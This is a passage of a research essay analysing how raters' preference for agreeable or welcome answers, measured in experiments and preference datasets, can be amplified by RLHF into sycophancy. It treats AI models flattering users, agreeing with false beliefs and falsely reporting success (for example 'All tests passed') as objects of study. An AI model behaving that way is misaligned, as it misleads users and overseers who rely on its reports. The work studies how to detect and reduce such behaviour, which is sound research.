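The extra falsehoods tended to favour the receiver's party. Senders chose a separate message for each of eleven beliefs the receiver might have started with, so Thaler could compare receivers who expected the same answer but supported different parties. Senders paid by rating were 7.1 percentage points more likely to lie when the lie suited the receiver's party than when the truth did. For the other senders, the difference was 0.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

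Paid senders also catered to what receivers expected. A receiver certain of the wrong answer would get a false message 24.8 points more often than one certain of the right answer. The receiver's party therefore had about the same effect as a 29-point change in expectations.

Receivers did not rate the paid senders' messages lower than the others, even though they knew how each sender earned money and had tried the sender's role in a practice round. They rated these messages 0.3 points higher, a difference too small to be meaningful. They did use other information about senders, rating political messages from their own party's supporters 6 points higher.

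Thaler's model shows why a reward for seeming truthful can make honesty a losing strategy. Suppose that ratings run from 0 to 1, and that a receiver's wishes add λ/2 to the rating of welcome news, up to the maximum, and subtract λ/2 from the rating of unwelcome news. If every sender told the truth, welcome news would get a rating of 1 and unwelcome news 1 − λ/2. Let γ be what a perfect rating is worth to the sender and τ what telling the truth is worth for its own sake. When the truth is unwelcome, the sender gets

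truth: γ(1 − λ/2) + τ

lie: γ

A sender gains by lying whenever γλ/2 is greater than τ. If the lean, λ, is 0.2, a sender will lie unless honesty is worth at least a tenth as much to them as a perfect rating. A sender who puts no value on honesty will lie if there is any lean at all.

### How closely this resembles training

A model trained with RLHF is much like the paid senders, since its reward depends on what a person believes about its answer. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers to prefer honest answers, but even such instructions only put raters in the position of Thaler's receivers. Nothing in the model's reward corresponds to τ unless developers reward honesty separately.

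But the senders overestimated how much receivers would favour welcome messages. They predicted that receivers who started with no opinion would rate welcome messages 30 points higher than unwelcome ones. The actual gap was 11.4 points, and some of that came from differences in what receivers expected. Training responds to the ratings people actually give, so a model's slant should depend on the raters' real lean rather than an exaggerated estimate of it. The senders also knew the right answer, which a model may not. Receivers judged only whether a message was true, while a rater choosing between two answers may care about many other things.

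The results also depended on what senders were paid for. Thaler paid a third group for seeming more truthful than a rival over the whole experiment, and this had no significant effect on how often they lied. The estimate was imprecise, but it suggests that rewarding individual messages, as standard RLHF does, is worse for honesty than rewarding a reputation.

### An estimate of the lean

The 11.4-point gap is a poor estimate of c because receivers already thought the answer that suited their party was 58.7% likely to be right. A rational receiver with that expectation would also put more trust in messages supporting that answer.

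Thaler removed this problem in a second experiment. Each of 50 receivers guessed a number that they thought the right answer was equally likely to be above or below. A computer then showed them two messages, one saying that the answer was above their guess and the other that it was below. Only one was true. Receivers earned 100 points for picking the true message, nothing for picking the false one and 55 for saying that both were equally likely to be true. Their own guess implied that both were equally likely, so they should always have taken the 55 points.

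The 48 receivers with a party preference picked the message that suited their party 38.4% of the time and the other message 29.2% of the time. They called the two equally likely in the remaining 32.4% of cases. If we split those cases evenly, the share for the message that suited their party is 54.6%.

This suggests a c of about 0.55 when two messages differ only in which one people would like to be true. The sample was small and the difference only just significant (p = 0.036), though a much larger experiment by Thaler found a similar difference. People may also care more about their own scan or software than about a national crime rate, in which case their preference for pleasing claims could be stronger there.

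A lean of this size has a limited effect by itself. If c is 0.55 and raters always reject the falsehoods they notice, a comforting falsehood wins most comparisons only when raters detect it less than 9% of the time. If they detect it more often, it needs another advantage to win most comparisons, such as a confident tone, the rater's expectations or a k well above zero.

Senders in the second experiment bet on which of the computer's messages a receiver would believe. Those who stood to gain chose false messages 14.5 percentage points more often when the falsehood suited the receiver's party. On each political question, between 56% and 63% of senders gave up some of their possible winnings to learn which party the receiver supported. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations may already have this kind of information.

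### Political news and payment for accuracy

Studies of news headlines also find that people favour claims that suit their politics, but that truth matters much more than politics when people are asked to judge accuracy. In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (2021), Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues showed about a thousand Americans true and false headlines. People called true headlines accurate about 56 percentage points more often than false ones, and headlines that suited their politics about 10 points more often than those that did not. When the researchers asked instead whether people would share the headlines, the difference was only 6 points for truth and 19 for politics.

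People who could tell true from false therefore made little use of that ability when they were asked about something other than truth. Raters asked to choose the "better" answer may likewise give truth less weight than raters asked to choose the true one.

Psychologists disagree about whether people accept pleasing falsehoods because they reason their way to the conclusion they want or because they don't think hard enough. Pennycook and Rand argued for the second explanation in *Lazy, not biased* (2019). They gave people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, and found that those who solved more of them were also better at telling true headlines from false ones, even when the headlines suited their own side. If people reasoned mainly to defend what they wanted to believe, the best reasoners should have been the most partisan.

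In *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* (2023), Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues tested the role of motivation by paying people for correct answers. Across four experiments with 3,364 Americans, payment made judgements more accurate and cut partisan bias by about 30%. Payment cannot give people knowledge they lack, so at least some of the bias must have come from people not trying to be accurate. But payment could have worked by making people more attentive, which would also fit Pennycook and Rand's account. The remaining bias could reflect honest differences in what people expected.

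Paying people for accuracy improved their judgements mainly by making them more willing to believe true headlines that favoured the other side. A similar bonus might therefore do more to stop AI raters rejecting unwelcome truths than to stop them believing welcome falsehoods. That would still help when raters compare an unwelcome truth with a welcome falsehood. However, Thaler's receivers favoured welcome messages even though they could earn money by being right, so payment is unlikely to remove that tendency.

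### Excusing a falsehood

People also judge some claims leniently even when they know the claims are false. In *It Could Have Been True* (2018), Effron told participants that certain political claims were false, then had some of them think about how each claim could have been true. These participants thought the claim less unethical to tell, but mostly when it suited their own politics. In *Misinformation and Morality* (2020), Effron and Raj found that people thought it less unethical to spread a false headline if they had seen it before, even when it was labelled as false and they did not believe it. In *It Might Become True* (2022), Helgason and Effron found similar leniency when people imagined that a falsehood might come true.

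The false claim "All tests passed" is easy to excuse if one test failed for a trivial reason, or if the agent could probably fix it in another minute. A rater who notices the falsehood might think it close enough to the truth. A report that hid a serious failure would be much harder to excuse this way, so k probably varies a great deal with how close the falsehood is to the truth.

None of this gives a value for k. Effron's participants judged how wrong it was to tell a falsehood, and a rater could forgive a false report but still choose a true one over it.

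### Chatbots that take the user's side

Studies of how people rate agreeable AI have often used personal advice, where people have most of the facts but may not want to face what they imply. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reported three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Participants did not know about that verdict, and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that did one or the other.

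Participants rated the quality of the agreeable replies 9% higher in the live chats, and 9% and 15% higher in the imagined disputes. They also trusted the agreeable AI more and thought they were more likely to use it again. The agreeable replies changed their view of the dispute too. When they wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had read an agreeable reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a critical one.

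In the live chats, participants rated the agreeable chatbot's quality 0.46 points higher than the critical one's on a seven-point scale. The published margin of error implies that individual ratings varied by about 1.4 points around the average. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the agreeable chatbot would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the critical one about 59% of the time. This is only a rough guide to how often people would choose the agreeable chatbot in a direct comparison, because each participant saw only one chatbot.

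It is also unclear how much of the difference arose because people like being agreed with. The researchers did not include a neutral chatbot, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. They told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. Since they had asked participants for ambiguous conflicts, some users would have been right to rate that chatbot poorly. This objection is weaker for the imagined disputes, where other people had already judged the writer to be in the wrong.

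The preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) released under the same title counted how often participants in the live chats described the AI, in their own comments, as objective or unbiased. About 7% of those with the agreeable chatbot did so, as did 8% of those with the critical one. Few people volunteered such remarks, but the similar rates suggest that many mistook agreement for a fair assessment, rather than seeing through the flattery and enjoying it anyway, which is evidence about c more than k.

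The paper is best known for another result, that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This is a difference in percentage points, not a ratio. In the preprint, humans endorsed the user's actions in 39.1% of general requests for advice and the models did so in 87% on average, which is 48 points higher and more than double the human rate. The other two sets of prompts described behaviour that people had condemned and behaviour that could cause harm, and the models endorsed 51% and 47% of it respectively. Averaging the 48-point gap with these two rates gives about 49.

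These rates also exclude most replies, because they did not clearly take a side. By the preprint's counts, models endorsed the user in about 25% of all replies to the advice requests, and humans did so in 12%. The models' rate is still twice as high, but the gap shrinks to 13 percentage points.

### Whether people know what they are choosing

In Ibrahim (2026), *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, most people who could choose between styles of AI response chose the sycophantic one. They chose it because it made them feel understood, not for the quality of its advice. This is closer to a high k, since people may favour a reply that they don't think is the most useful. But wanting to feel understood is different from accepting a statement you know is false.

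Which chatbot people rate more highly can depend on what researchers ask them. Lee (2026), in the Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), describes an experiment by Hall and Hart. They had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or one with no special instructions. People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. But those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, and wrote longer and more thoughtful replies.

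A developer who asked these people how much they enjoyed the conversation would reward validation, while one who asked how much they learned would reward challenge. The ordinary chatbot had about the same effects as the validating one. Hall and Hart studied a single conversation on a single topic, and people who feel they have learned something may not make better decisions.

People can also come to trust an agreeable chatbot without wanting it to agree with them. Batista and Griffiths (2026) show this in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* with a game in which players see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to work out the rule behind them. The rule is that all three numbers must be even. Suppose a player guesses that the numbers must be even and go up by two, and the chatbot offers 8, 10, 12 as another example. These numbers fit the guess, so the player becomes more confident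 in it.

A perfectly rational player who didn't know how the chatbot chose its examples would make the same mistake. Suppose the player thinks the narrow rule and the true one are equally likely, and that only one in twenty sets of even numbers goes up by two (an invented figure). If the chatbot picked at random from the examples that fit the rule, two that go up by two would be strong evidence for the narrow rule, with odds of 400 to 1 in its favour. But a chatbot that picks examples to match the player's guess would produce the same two under either rule, so they are no evidence for the narrow one.

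Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people. After three rounds, 29.5% of those who saw random examples had found the rule, compared with only 8.4% of those whose chatbot confirmed their guesses and 5.9% of those who used an ordinary version of GPT-5.1. Both chatbots also left people more confident. Some of the trust in Cheng's live chats could have arisen this way over eight rounds of one-sided argument. If so, an agreeable model lowers d by convincing its raters, who then reward it for what they believe is true.

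### An experiment that would separate the views

An experiment could separate these explanations by independently varying whether raters can check a claim and whether the false claim is good or bad news. Each rater would compare pairs of reports, one true and one false, on two attempts by a coding agent to repair a program. In half the pairs, both attempts failed but one is reported as a success. In the other half, both worked but one is reported as a failure. Half the raters would also get the complete test results for both attempts.

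The researchers would have to match the reports for length, tone and detail, and tell raters that attempts succeed half the time. Otherwise, differences in style or raters' expectations could produce the same results as a preference for good news.

The table shows how often the false report would win under each explanation. The figures are invented and come from the small model, with the detection rate set to zero without the test results and 90% with them.

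| Explanation | No results, false success | No results, false failure | Results, false success | Results, false failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters only lack knowledge | 50% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Raters score the likely outcome | 60% | 40% | 6% | 4% |
| Raters like good news even when they know it is false | 60% | 40% | 24% | 9% |

If raters only lack knowledge, good and bad news should do equally well in both conditions. If they score the likely outcome, false claims of success should have an advantage over false claims of failure that almost disappears once raters see the results. If they like good news for its own sake, as in the experiments on people who deliver bad news, some of that advantage should remain. The last row assumes that 20% of raters who notice that a claim of success is false choose it anyway, compared with 5% of those who notice that a claim of failure is false.

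The test results have to show conclusively whether a report of success is true. In the earlier calculation based on Lang and colleagues' model, a rater who was only fairly sure that a report was false would still choose it, so with weak evidence the second and third rows would look alike.

The view that ratings are mostly sound makes nearly the same predictions as the first row. Its defenders would add that most real comparisons resemble those with test results, or that raters usually know enough to judge without test results. This experiment could not settle either point. Someone would have to examine a sample of real rating tasks to find out how many claims the raters could check.

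A second version could use two contradictory reports about a single attempt. Raters who care only about the outcome should then have no preference, as with two reports of the same medical scan. Thaler's second experiment used this design, and receivers still favoured the welcome message about 55% of the time. This suggests that wishes affect what people believe, as well as how they value the outcomes they believe in. But Thaler's receivers had no evidence to consult, so the experiment doesn't show whether the preference would persist if they could check decisively which message was true.

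*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Liao and Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong. Tools for verifying the information made people more sceptical. Scepticism alone would not be enough in the proposed experiment, because a rater who distrusts every report has no reason to choose the true one.

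To measure k, the researchers would also need to ask raters which report they believed. They could then measure k directly from the raters who identify the false report and still prefer it. Asking about truth first might make people choose more honestly, so this question should come after the choice. A separate group should answer only the question about belief, to show whether choosing affects what people say they believe.

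The experiment would not need to be very large. Roughly 390 independent judgements in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between win rates of 55% and 45%. The raters should include developers judging work on their own programs as well as crowdworkers, because a crowdworker has little reason to hope that a stranger's tests passed.

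## Whether preference datasets favour comforting falsehoods

Several companies and research groups have published the choices their raters made, so researchers can check real ratings for bias without running a new experiment. The main studies count answers that agree with the user, a category that only partly overlaps with comforting falsehoods.

### Agreement and truth in Anthropic's data

The first evidence came from Sharma and colleagues, who analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the dataset of crowdworkers' choices that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then used these labels to predict which answer the crowdworker had picked:

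P(A beats B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here σ is the logistic function, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a given feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they have the same amount. Each α is the weight of that feature, which the researchers estimated from the choices.

The formula predicted 71.3% of the choices in pairs held back for testing. A preference model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72%. Even the strongest feature raised an answer's chance of being chosen only from 50% to about 56%, but an answer ahead on five features of that strength would be chosen 77% of the time.

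Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer raters preferred, although an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also helped an answer win, but when the user is wrong, an answer cannot both agree with them and be truthful. Suppose, using invented figures, that agreement alone raises an answer's win rate to 56% and truthfulness alone raises it to 54%. Other things being equal, an answer that agreed with a false belief would then beat a truthful correction 52% of the time. If the two effects swapped sizes, the correction would win 52% of the time instead.

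The formula also gives agreement the same weight whether the user is right or wrong. If users were usually right, the average effect would be positive even if crowdworkers rewarded agreement with true beliefs and punished agreement with false ones. Optimism was another feature, but it includes true good news as well as false, so its weight can't show whether raters reward false good news.

GPT-4's labels are a further weakness. Sharma and colleagues checked some by hand and argued that a few errors would not matter in such a large dataset. That is reasonable if the errors are random. But if a persuasive falsehood fooled the crowdworker and GPT-4 also labelled it as true, the analysis would count that as a preference for the truth.

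### Separating valid claims from invalid ones

In a later Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined whether raters still prefer agreement when the user is wrong. They used an AI grader, Gemini 3 Flash, which first identifies the user's claims and labels the validity of each.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Accurate and well supported | The Earth orbits the Sun |
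| Partially valid | Some truth, but an important qualification is missing | Cutting all carbs is the healthiest diet |
| Invalid | Evidence refutes it | The Great Wall is visible from space |
| Unsupported | Testable, but without good evidence | Turmeric cures arthritis |
| Contested | Experts disagree | Remote work is more productive |
| Religious or value-based | Rests on faith or moral values | |
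| Unverifiable | About the user's own experience | My boss yelled at me today |

The grader then scores how each answer treats the claim, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this the agreeability score. They summarise it across many pairs with a win–loss margin:

margin = P(preferred answer is more agreeable) − P(preferred answer is less agreeable)

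If raters' choices had nothing to do with agreement, the margin would be zero. Pairs with equal scores count towards neither probability.

The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. Besides HH-RLHF, they used Chatbot Arena, a public website where people choose between answers from two models, and Community Alignment, in which annotators in five countries choose one of four answers. They split each four-way choice into pairs.

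| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

When two answers had different agreeableness scores, the more agreeable one won 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. This is a weak preference, and some of it is probably justified, because an answer that agrees with a user who is right should usually win.

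### When the user is wrong

Raters who cared only about truth would produce a positive margin on valid claims and a negative one on invalid claims. Raters who cared only about agreement would produce about the same margin on both. The table gives the margins, in percentage points, for several kinds of claim.

| Kind of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
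| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Moral and interpersonal claims include judgements about other people. In one of the study's examples, a tenant wants to use several accounts to ruin a negligent landlord's ratings and says the landlord deserves it. When such claims were invalid, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, the largest margin in the table. The margin was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and slightly negative in Community Alignment.

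The figure of −2.3 is weak evidence that Community Alignment's annotators penalise undeserved agreement. The table includes any group with more than 100 comparisons, but with so many ties, distinguishing −2.3 from zero would take roughly 2,200 independent comparisons. The figure of 23.4 is more reliable, because even 100 comparisons would give a margin of error of only about 13 points.

Other breakdowns fit the pattern less well. When users made an invalid claim but invited criticism, the margin was −3.5 in Chatbot Arena, +6.7 in HH-RLHF and +4.1 in Community Alignment. Among Community Alignment's American annotators, it was +10.1 for invalid factual claims and +3.4 for valid ones, though the first figure comes from only 375 comparisons. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is often largest where agreement is appropriate, which describes HH-RLHF better than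 Chatbot Arena.

The study also flagged answers that failed to challenge a claim needing correction or wrongly challenged a claim. These flags come closer to measuring how often a false answer wins, which is the question in the small model. The win rates below are calculated from the published figures and use only pairs in which only one answer had the flag.

| Dataset | Answer that wrongly agreed won | Answer that wrongly challenged won |
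|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 58% | 41% |
| Chatbot Arena | 55% | 26% |
| Community Alignment | 50% | 39% |

A reward model that fitted these pairs would score undeserved agreement slightly higher in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. A win rate of 58% corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.3. The effect looks smaller in the study's summary, at 2.3 points in HH-RLHF and 2.0 in Chatbot Arena, because the summary includes the 80% or more of pairs in which both answers had the same flag.

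Chatbot Arena voters rejected three quarters of the answers that wrongly challenged the user, but fewer than half of those that wrongly agreed. If voters could not tell who was right, they should have rejected about half of each kind, other things being equal. They may have had both some ability to recognise the truth and a preference for agreement. Both would favour answers that agreed when the user was right, but they would largely cancel out when the user was wrong. However, these answers may also have been better or worse in other ways.

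### Different raters and different answers

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the datasets differ partly because the raters had different roles. Chatbot Arena voters ask their own questions, so a voter who describes a quarrel may be choosing between an answer that takes their side and one that blames them. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were paid to choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request, so they had less reason to feel hurt by a correction.

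The effect of higher stakes fits this explanation. As the stakes of the user's claim rose from low to high, the margin grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. People asking about their own lives may want reassurance most when a lot depends on the answer, while crowdworkers may become more careful when bad advice could do serious harm.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Community Alignment annotators may have judged the answers with more attention to values. The instructions do not obviously encourage such detachment, since Zhang, Milli and colleagues, who created the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), told annotators to follow their own opinions, not an outside standard.

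The way Zhang and colleagues produced the answers may matter more. They wanted to learn how people's values differ, but had found that models tend to give answers reflecting similar values, so they asked a single model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values. For instance, one answer might offer a grieving user religious comfort and another secular advice. Annotators could choose between these for reasons unrelated to whether the user was right. This would help explain both the many ties in agreeability and the weak preference among the remaining pairs.

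In Chatbot Arena, by contrast, the two answers usually come from different models. If the better model is also more agreeable, its answers will win for their quality and produce a positive margin for agreement even if voters don't care about it. The margin could also hide a real preference for agreement if the better model corrects people more often.

The datasets also differ in subject matter. About 92% of the HH-RLHF examples contained factual content, compared with 59% of those in Community Alignment, where 37% concerned how users saw themselves. Language does not seem to explain the small margin in Community Alignment, which was only 0.7 points among its English examples.

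Because so many things differ at once, the comparison can't show how much the instructions matter. To find out, researchers could give the same pairs to the people who wrote the questions, to people asked to imagine they had written them, and to outside judges told to put accuracy first.

### Kind wording and accepted assumptions

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, looked for softer forms of agreement in four datasets. They took about 1,400 personal questions from PRISM, UltraFeedback and LMSys, and 10,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, split evenly between its helpfulness and harmlessness data. UltraFeedback's ratings came from GPT-4, but it supplied only 99 of the questions. GPT-4o then marked each answer on ELEPHANT's three measures. Each cell gives the rate for preferred answers, then for rejected ones.

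| Behaviour | Personal questions | HH-RLHF, helpful | HH-RLHF, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validates feelings | 38% / 33% | 4% / 4% | 6% / 4% |
| Avoids direct guidance | 58% / 54% | 45% / 51% | 49% / 31% |
| Accepts assumptions | 18% / 19% | 79% / 60% | 31% / 49% |

Preferred answers to the personal questions were somewhat more soothing and less direct, but no more likely to accept the user's assumptions. In HH-RLHF as a whole, preferred and rejected answers also accepted assumptions equally often (55%), but preferred answers did so much more often in the helpful half and much less often in the harmless half. Cheng and colleagues think refusals probably explain the lower rate in the harmless half, because refusing a harmful request also challenges it.

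The 19-point gap in the helpful half is the strongest sign in this study that raters reward agreement, but answering a question often means accepting its assumptions. For example, a helpful answer to someone who asks how to bake bread accepts that they want to bake it. The scores do not separate sound assumptions from false ones, so they leave open the same question as Sharma's regression.

The validation scores don't separate kindness from flattery either. *FIGS* (2026), which introduces a competing test of sycophancy, describes cold replies designed to get the lowest scores on all three measures. The replies passed ELEPHANT, but most failed a separate check for an appropriate amount of validation. Raters who preferred the more soothing answers may therefore have been rewarding kindness towards people with personal problems, with no falsehood involved.

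### Falsehoods that these studies miss

All of these measures can miss a false "All tests passed", because the statement need not agree with anything the developer said. Bhattacharjee and colleagues would have excluded a plain request to fix a program from their sample, since it makes no claim. If the developer had added that the fault was in the login page, their grader would have scored what the agent said about the login page and could have missed the false report about the tests. Sharma's regression did include a general label for truthfulness, but GPT-4, which assigned the label, saw only the conversation and could not have run the tests.

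Agreeing with a user can be less comforting than disagreeing, as when the user says "I'm a failure". In Community Alignment, the margin was −7.7 points for unsupported claims that users made about themselves, and −14.2 among American annotators for contested ones. Because the agreeability score counts both as disagreement, these figures could mean that annotators wanted the model to challenge users' inflated opinions of themselves, or that they wanted it to reassure users who were too hard on themselves, whether or not the reassurance was true.

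The validity labels are least reliable for claims that raters cannot verify. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that an AI grader may miss the same factual errors as other models. If it labels a false claim valid, raters who reward agreement with that claim will appear to be rewarding the truth. The false claims it mislabels are probably also hard for raters to check, so the claims labelled invalid would mostly be falsehoods that are easier to detect.

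This error could be large. In the earlier example with easy and hard topics, the false answer won 40% of comparisons overall but only 16% of those on easy topics. If the grader recognised only falsehoods on easy topics, a study would report 16%, and raters would appear to be doing well.

In tests on 299 answers, the grader agreed with the majority of three human judges 92% of the time. The judges were study authors who had discussed their disagreements first. The grader caught every case of inappropriate agreement they identified, but also flagged 24 answers in which they found none. These results show only that the grader and the judges usually agreed, and both could have missed a falsehood that was hard to check.

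AI graders agreed with one another much less when they scored the preference data. Gemini 3 Flash flagged 42% of answers for inappropriate agreement, while Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 31% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 32%. When judging which answer in a pair was more agreeable, or whether the two were equal, any two graders gave the same verdict only 54% to 61% of the time. All three still found an overall preference for agreement in every dataset, with margins of 7.1 to 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 to 10.2 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 to 3.4 in Community Alignment. Random grading errors would tend to pull these margins towards zero, so the real preference may be somewhat stronger.

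A weak preference in the data would fit Yang and colleagues' finding that sycophancy was largely in place before preference training. But a weak preference can affect a model if it appears in enough of the data, as Blank and colleagues found with OLMo 3's preference pairs. Small random samples made the model less sycophantic than the full dataset did, but about 75,000 pairs, less than 30% of the data, were enough to produce the full effect. No human rated those pairs, though. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined human choices but did not train a model on them, so their margins do not show how much sycophancy those choices would produce.

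## How training enlarges a small bias in ratings

If raters pick a comforting falsehood over the truth 52% of the time, a model trained on their choices may tell the falsehood far more often than that. This can happen because the reward model scores the falsehood slightly higher, and the last stage of RLHF favours whatever scores highest. The size of the increase depends largely on how strongly that stage optimises for the score.

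### From a 52% win rate to a 93% habit

Developers usually want the last stage to raise the reward without moving the model too far from where it started. They combine the two aims in one quantity, which training tries to make as large as possible:

average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how differently two models spread their probability over the possible answers. Here β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation. Lang and colleagues used β for a different quantity, a rater's consistency.

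The best solution to this problem has a known form:

new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

Z is a number that makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Suppose 20% of a model's answers are comforting falsehoods, so the odds of one are 0.25. A 52% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of 0.08, so training multiplies those odds by exp(0.08/β). At β = 0.1 the multiplier is about 2.2, and the share of falsehoods rises to 36%. At β = 0.02 the multiplier is about 55, and the share rises to 93%.

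| Falsehood's win rate | Reward gap | Share after training, β = 0.1 | Share after training, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | −0.08 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 52% | +0.08 | 36% | 93% |
| 60% | +0.41 | 94% | over 99.9% |

A few hundred ratings would not reliably distinguish a 48% win rate from a 52% one, but at β = 0.02 that difference determines whether training nearly eliminates the falsehoods or makes them nearly universal.

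The example assumes that all comforting falsehoods earn the same reward and all true answers earn a single, slightly lower one. It also assumes that training reaches the best solution, but real runs stop short of it. The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

### When training raises sycophancy and when it lowers it

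Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens when rewards vary within each type of answer. They define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied, but their first theorem holds for any behaviour, including telling comforting falsehoods. For a behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't, it becomes

change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

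Here p is the behaviour's share of answers before training, m₁ is the average of exp(reward/β) over the answers that show it, and m₀ is the same average over the rest. (The paper's β is the inverse of the β used here.) Since p(1 − p) and Z can't be negative, the behaviour becomes more common exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀.

Because of the factor p(1 − p), training enlarges a behaviour very little if the starting model hardly ever shows it. With a 52% win rate and β = 0.1, a falsehood that makes up 0.1% of answers would grow only to 0.2%. A model that almost always answers correctly, whatever the user believes, is therefore fairly safe, although at β = 0.02 the same falsehood would reach 5%.

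To connect the result to ratings, Shapira and colleagues pair every sycophantic answer with every answer that corrects the user. They use the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the sycophantic answer's win rate in each pair into a reward gap, then average the gaps. If the reward model fits the ratings exactly, a positive average means that sycophantic answers receive higher rewards on average, and light optimisation will make them more common. If the fit is imperfect, the average gap has to be large enough to outweigh the errors.

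Comforting falsehoods can win most comparisons and still earn a lower average reward than the truth, because a few heavy losses can outweigh many narrow wins. In an invented example, all true answers earn the same reward. Nine in ten comforting falsehoods are subtle and beat the truth 60% of the time, while the tenth is blatant and wins only 1% of the time. The falsehoods win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average reward is 0.09 below the truth's, so very light training would slightly reduce their share of the model's answers.

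Strong training would do the opposite. Because m₁ is an average of exponentials, the highest-scoring answers dominate it when β is small. At β = 0.1, the falsehoods in this example would grow from 20% of answers to 93%, and nearly all of them would be subtle ones that raters miss. Training would have removed the blatant ones, which raters catch, so a developer who looked only for those would conclude that the ratings had worked.

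Developers can also use a reward model without further training through best-of-N sampling, which takes N answers to the same prompt and keeps the one that scores highest. Only the order of the scores matters. If 20% of answers are falsehoods and all of them score even slightly above the true answers, the method returns a falsehood whenever the sample contains one, which happens 59% of the time with four answers and 97% with sixteen.

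Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions in which a user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the answers endorsing the mistake scored higher on average. Best-of-N sampling made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others.

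This is partly expected, since reward scores were used both to sort the questions and to pick the answers. But the answers used for sorting came from a different model, so the bias in the rewards carried over from one model's writing to another's. On most of these questions, optimising harder also made the model more willing to correct the user.

A bias in the data doesn't always show up in the trained model. Yang and colleagues found a bias in the data for all three of their model families, but in most cases preference training didn't make the models more sycophantic.

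Shapira and colleagues suggest that some raters favour agreement because they share the user's misconception. If so, reward models trained on people's ratings of answers to their own prompts should be more sycophantic than those trained on independent raters' judgments. This is a conjecture they haven't tested.

### A penalty that stops the growth

The correction that Shapira and colleagues propose is to subtract a penalty, λ, from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the notation used here, the smallest penalty that prevents an increase is

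λ = β ln(m₁/m₀)

or zero if m₁ is no greater than m₀. In the first worked example, λ equals the reward gap of 0.08, and the share of falsehoods stays at 20%. Many cruder penalties would also hold the share down. The advantage of this one is that, among all models no more sycophantic than the starting model, it produces the one closest to what ordinary training would have given. It should therefore sacrifice as little as possible of whatever else the ratings taught.

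The penalty aims only to keep sycophancy at its starting level. It also can't improve the mix of falsehoods. In the example with subtle and blatant falsehoods, the corrected model would still tell falsehoods 20% of the time, and nearly all of them would now be subtle.

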